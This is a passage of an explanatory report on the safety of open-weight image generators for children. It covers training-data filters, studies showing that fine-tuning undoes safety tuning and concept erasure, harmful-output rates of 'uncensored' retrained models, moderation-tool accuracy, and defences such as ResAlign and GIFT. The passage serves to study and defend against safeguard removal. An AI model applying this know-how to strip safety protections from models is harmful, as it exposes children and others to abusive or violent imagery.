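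The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, explained the change by telling users that Stability AI had to block either pictures of children or pornography, because a model that could make both was a recipe for disaster, as Fortune (2022) reported. Some users called this censorship, and one compared the model to an artist's brush, which nobody restricts. Mostaque replied that people could still train the model further on adult pictures, according to The Decoder. He may have calmed some critics, but he also conceded that the filter wouldn't stop anyone determined to undo it.

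As a side effect, the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks the company released version 2.1, made by training 2.0 further with the threshold raised to 0.98. If the detector's scores were accurate probabilities, the old setting would have removed a picture with a 20% chance of being unsafe, while the new one would have kept a picture with a 95% chance. Stability AI said the new filter was less aggressive but still removed adult content. It probably did remove the most obvious cases, but a threshold of 0.98 must let many doubtful ones through.

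Neither filter made Stable Diffusion suitable for children. Version 2.0 produced less nudity than version 1.4 but no less violence, and version 2.1 did little better than version 1.5 on the I2P prompts as a whole.

Releasing a new version of a model doesn't replace the copies people already have. Researchers later found hateful material and child abuse images in the training dataset LAION-5B. A cleaned dataset followed, but models trained on the original are still widely used.

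### Why later training can undo a safeguard

Fine-tuning teaches a model to draw things it can't yet draw, such as a particular dog or a new style of illustration. The weights don't record whether the developer left a subject out deliberately or never thought of it, so fine-tuning can also teach the model subjects that were filtered out of its original training data.

Safety tuning and concept erasure often leave much of a model's visual knowledge intact, so it has even less to relearn. They also change the weights only slightly, and further training can undo those changes, even unintentionally.

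Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, found that many safety-tuned models became unsafe again after further training on harmless pictures. The models still generated good-looking pictures, so a developer might not notice. Training a small adapter weakened most of the stronger safeguards less than retraining all the weights did.

A developer making a children's product might download a safety-tuned model, train it on storybook illustrations to give it a gentler style, and make it less safe in the process. The original model's published unsafe rate would no longer apply, so the developer would have to test again. People would also need to check the new pictures for violence. In a comparison with human annotators on 250 pictures, Alam and colleagues' automatic judge missed 17% of the violent ones, more than in any other category.

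### Five open models, two of them altered

Some people retrain open-weight models to remove restrictions and then share the results. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) compared two such models with three standard ones. They switched off the separate safety checkers to see what the models themselves would draw. Eight annotators rated 1,500 pictures, with at least four ratings for each. The pictures came from harmless news captions and from prompts asking for five kinds of harmful content, including violence and sexual content.

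The table gives the share of pictures that showed what the harmful prompts asked for, even mildly:

| Model | Violence | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 74% | 32% |
| Altered version of SDXL | 96% | 50% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 98% | 36% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 94% | 66% |
| Altered version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 84% | 54% |
| Average | 89.2% | 47.6% |

The highest rating, "extreme", went to 46.8% of the pictures from violent prompts and 6% of those from sexual prompts. The harmless captions produced one violent picture and two sexual ones out of 250.

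The clearest comparison, between SDXL and its altered version, suggests that altering the model made it less safe. Each percentage for a single model is based on only 50 pictures, so the rise in sexual content from 32% to 50% could be due to chance, but the rise in violence is too large for chance to be a likely explanation. In a larger set of pictures made from sexual prompts, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 33% of those from the altered version and 11% of those from SDXL.

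Standard models are not necessarily safe without their checkers. Annotators found the highest rate of sexual content in FLUX.1-dev's pictures, although OpenAI's service flagged only about 10% of the model's pictures in the larger set. Perhaps its pictures were milder, or of a kind the service tends to miss. All three standard models did badly on violence, which fits the pattern of developers filtering out nudity and leaving most violence in.

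Giakoumoglou and colleagues also measured how well three moderation tools recognised the harmful pictures. "Found" is the share of harmful pictures that a tool flagged, and "correct" is the share of its flags that were right:

| Tool | Violence: found | Violence: correct | Sexual: found | Sexual: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 69% | 93% | 30% | 98% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 63% | 94% | 71% | 65% |
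| Google's ShieldGemma | 37% | 59% | 20% | 10% |

These figures use a threshold of 0.5 for every tool. OpenAI's service was much better at ranking pictures than you would expect from its 30%. It would score a random sexual picture higher than a random harmless one about 92% of the time. A children's app could therefore catch far more sexual pictures by lowering the threshold, but it would also get more false alarms. None of the categories covered pictures that are merely frightening, and all the annotators had a Greek cultural background, so the results are weak evidence of what would upset a six-year-old.

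Another kind of detector is designed to recognise pictures made by image generators. One called SPAI, trained on harmless pictures, gave safe images an average score of 88% and the most extreme ones 80%. After further training on pictures from social media, some of them explicit, it gave the extreme images an average of 97%. Such a detector helps a platform label a picture or trace where it came from, but it doesn't show whether the picture is suitable for a child.

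### Training a model to stay safe

Since developers can't control what happens after a download, some researchers try to make the safeguard itself harder to undo. ResAlign, by Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, rehearses the later training in advance. It minimises

loss = L(θ) + α · R(θ) + β · [L(θ′) − L(θ)]

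Here θ stands for the model's weights and θ′ for the weights after a simulated round of further training. L decreases as the model gets worse at drawing unsafe pictures, and R penalises changes to harmless pictures. The term in brackets measures how much unsafe ability comes back.

Suppose two versions of a model both have L = −0.90, but the rehearsal raises L to −0.40 in the first and only to −0.85 in the second. If β = 0.5 and we ignore R, the first has a loss of −0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = −0.65 and the second has a loss of −0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = −0.875. The second therefore scores better under ResAlign, whereas the two would score the same under an ordinary erasure method.

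The researchers show that this roughly amounts to looking for a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect L. If L depended on a single weight and had curvature k, a small random shift of size s would raise it by about ½ks² on average. With s = 0.1, that is 0.5 when k = 100 but only 0.005 when k = 1. The argument assumes a random shift, but someone who trains a model on prohibited pictures pushes the weights in a chosen direction, so a flat region offers less protection.

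To test ResAlign, the researchers trained safeguarded versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on two collections treated as harmless, then ran the sexual prompts from I2P. NudeNet, which tends to overcount, judged the pictures:

| Method | Before further training | After the first collection | After the second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
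| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

The original model's rate was 36%, so SafeGen lost nearly all of its benefit, and AdvUnlearn lost most of its benefit on the second collection. ResAlign kept most of its benefit and hardly affected ordinary pictures, with a CLIP score of 31.0 against the original's 31.2.

Much of ResAlign's advantage came from simulating many kinds of later training. When it simulated only one kind, the unsafe rate after training on the first collection was 18.3%. Varying the pictures lowered the rate to 3.2%, and varying the training settings as well lowered it to 1.9%. When the researchers mixed prohibited pictures into the later training, every method became less safe, though ResAlign held up best. They regard perfect resistance to deliberate retraining as "inherently difficult-if not impossible", because a model that learns new subjects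 easily can also relearn a removed one.

GIFT, by Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, is aimed at deliberate retraining. It alternates ordinary training on safe pictures with changes to the cross-attention layers that minimise

loss = −E + β · Σ (z_j − n_j)²

E is the model's error on the unwanted pictures, so the first term makes the model worse at drawing them. In the second term, z_j is the activations of layer j when the model processes such a picture, and n_j is random noise with the same mean and variance. This term scrambles the information inside the network that later training could otherwise use to rebuild the concept.

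The researchers tested GIFT on objects, art styles and explicit pictures. After ESD erased Van Gogh's style from the model, retraining quickly brought it back. With GIFT, the style took about six times as long to return, and even then the model mostly copied the pictures it had just been trained on and couldn't paint a new subject in that style. When retrained on explicit pictures, the model protected by GIFT produced noise or failed images. An older method, IMMA, resisted retraining at least as well but made the model much worse at producing harmless pictures.

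However, GIFT handles one concept at a time and needs representative examples of it. Examples can represent nudity fairly well, but not pictures that frighten children, which range from corpses to clowns. GIFT may also degrade safe pictures that look similar to the unwanted ones, as concept erasure can.

Evidence on weapons is limited. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) presents SHACE, a method that kept "gun" erased through three kinds of further training on unrelated subjects, such as a vase, even when one kind lasted three times as long. Several other methods erased the gun at first but became less effective with further training.

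The strongest doubts come from *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested four methods, including IMMA, and found that protection weakened or vanished when the later training differed from what the defender had anticipated. Its image-generation tests used art styles, and it did not test ResAlign, GIFT or SHACE. But the result fits ResAlign's own figures, which were poor until the rehearsals were varied.

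For now, these defences seem most useful to honest developers, who might otherwise weaken a safeguard without noticing. They only delay a determined adult, who can also choose a model without such protection.

### Hosting sites, detection and law

Sites that host models can refuse or remove some of them. In April 2024 Civitai, a site where people share image models, joined Stability AI and other companies in making child safety commitments that cover how they develop, distribute and maintain models. Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, organised the commitments with the group All Tech Is Human. Civitai agreed to report on its progress every three months and Stability AI every year, according to Portnoff. Thorn based its first public report on a survey of the companies, so the evidence depends heavily on their own accounts.

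These commitments cover the sexual abuse of children but not violent or frightening pictures. Both altered models in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' assessment were openly available on community sites. A site's rules also stop applying once someone has downloaded a model, though removing the model still makes it harder for casual users, including teenagers, to find.

Detection has a similar limit. Since July 2024 Stability AI has had access to a list of digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Stability AI joins IWF’s mission to make internet a safer space* (2024). Like the lists that xAI used, it is little help against newly generated pictures. The company also does not see what a model generates on a private computer, so a picture can be detected only after someone uploads it.

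*Stable Safety* states that the licence for Stability AI's most capable models forbids unlawful or exploitative use. This gives the company grounds to act against a business that breaks the terms, but it doesn't prevent misuse. Criminal law applies whatever the licence permits, and can punish people who make child abuse material or share intimate pictures of others without consent. Neither the licence nor the law is much help with a picture that is legal but gives a child nightmares. Only the app's maker or a nearby adult can keep such a picture from the child.

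### The case for open release

In a 2023 submission to the US Senate, Stability AI argued that open models promote "safety through scrutiny", make it easier for new companies to compete, and spread control over an important technology. The company also says that researchers and authorities can "look under the hood".

The argument that open weights allow outside scrutiny is strong. Gandikota and colleagues needed the weights to develop their erasure method, and Xiang and colleagues needed them to expose its limits. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same tests on ChatGPT's image generator. Much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of safeguards comes from open models, so these models can look worse than hosted ones, whose failures are harder to study.

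Open models also let small teams build image generators for children. Imagination Tool's team, for example, built its checks around an existing Stable Diffusion model instead of training one. With an open-weight model, a school or museum could run the whole system on its own computer, so that children's requests never reach an outside company. A developer who has checked thousands of dragon images from an open model can also keep using the version that made them, whereas a hosted model can change overnight and make earlier safety tests out of date.
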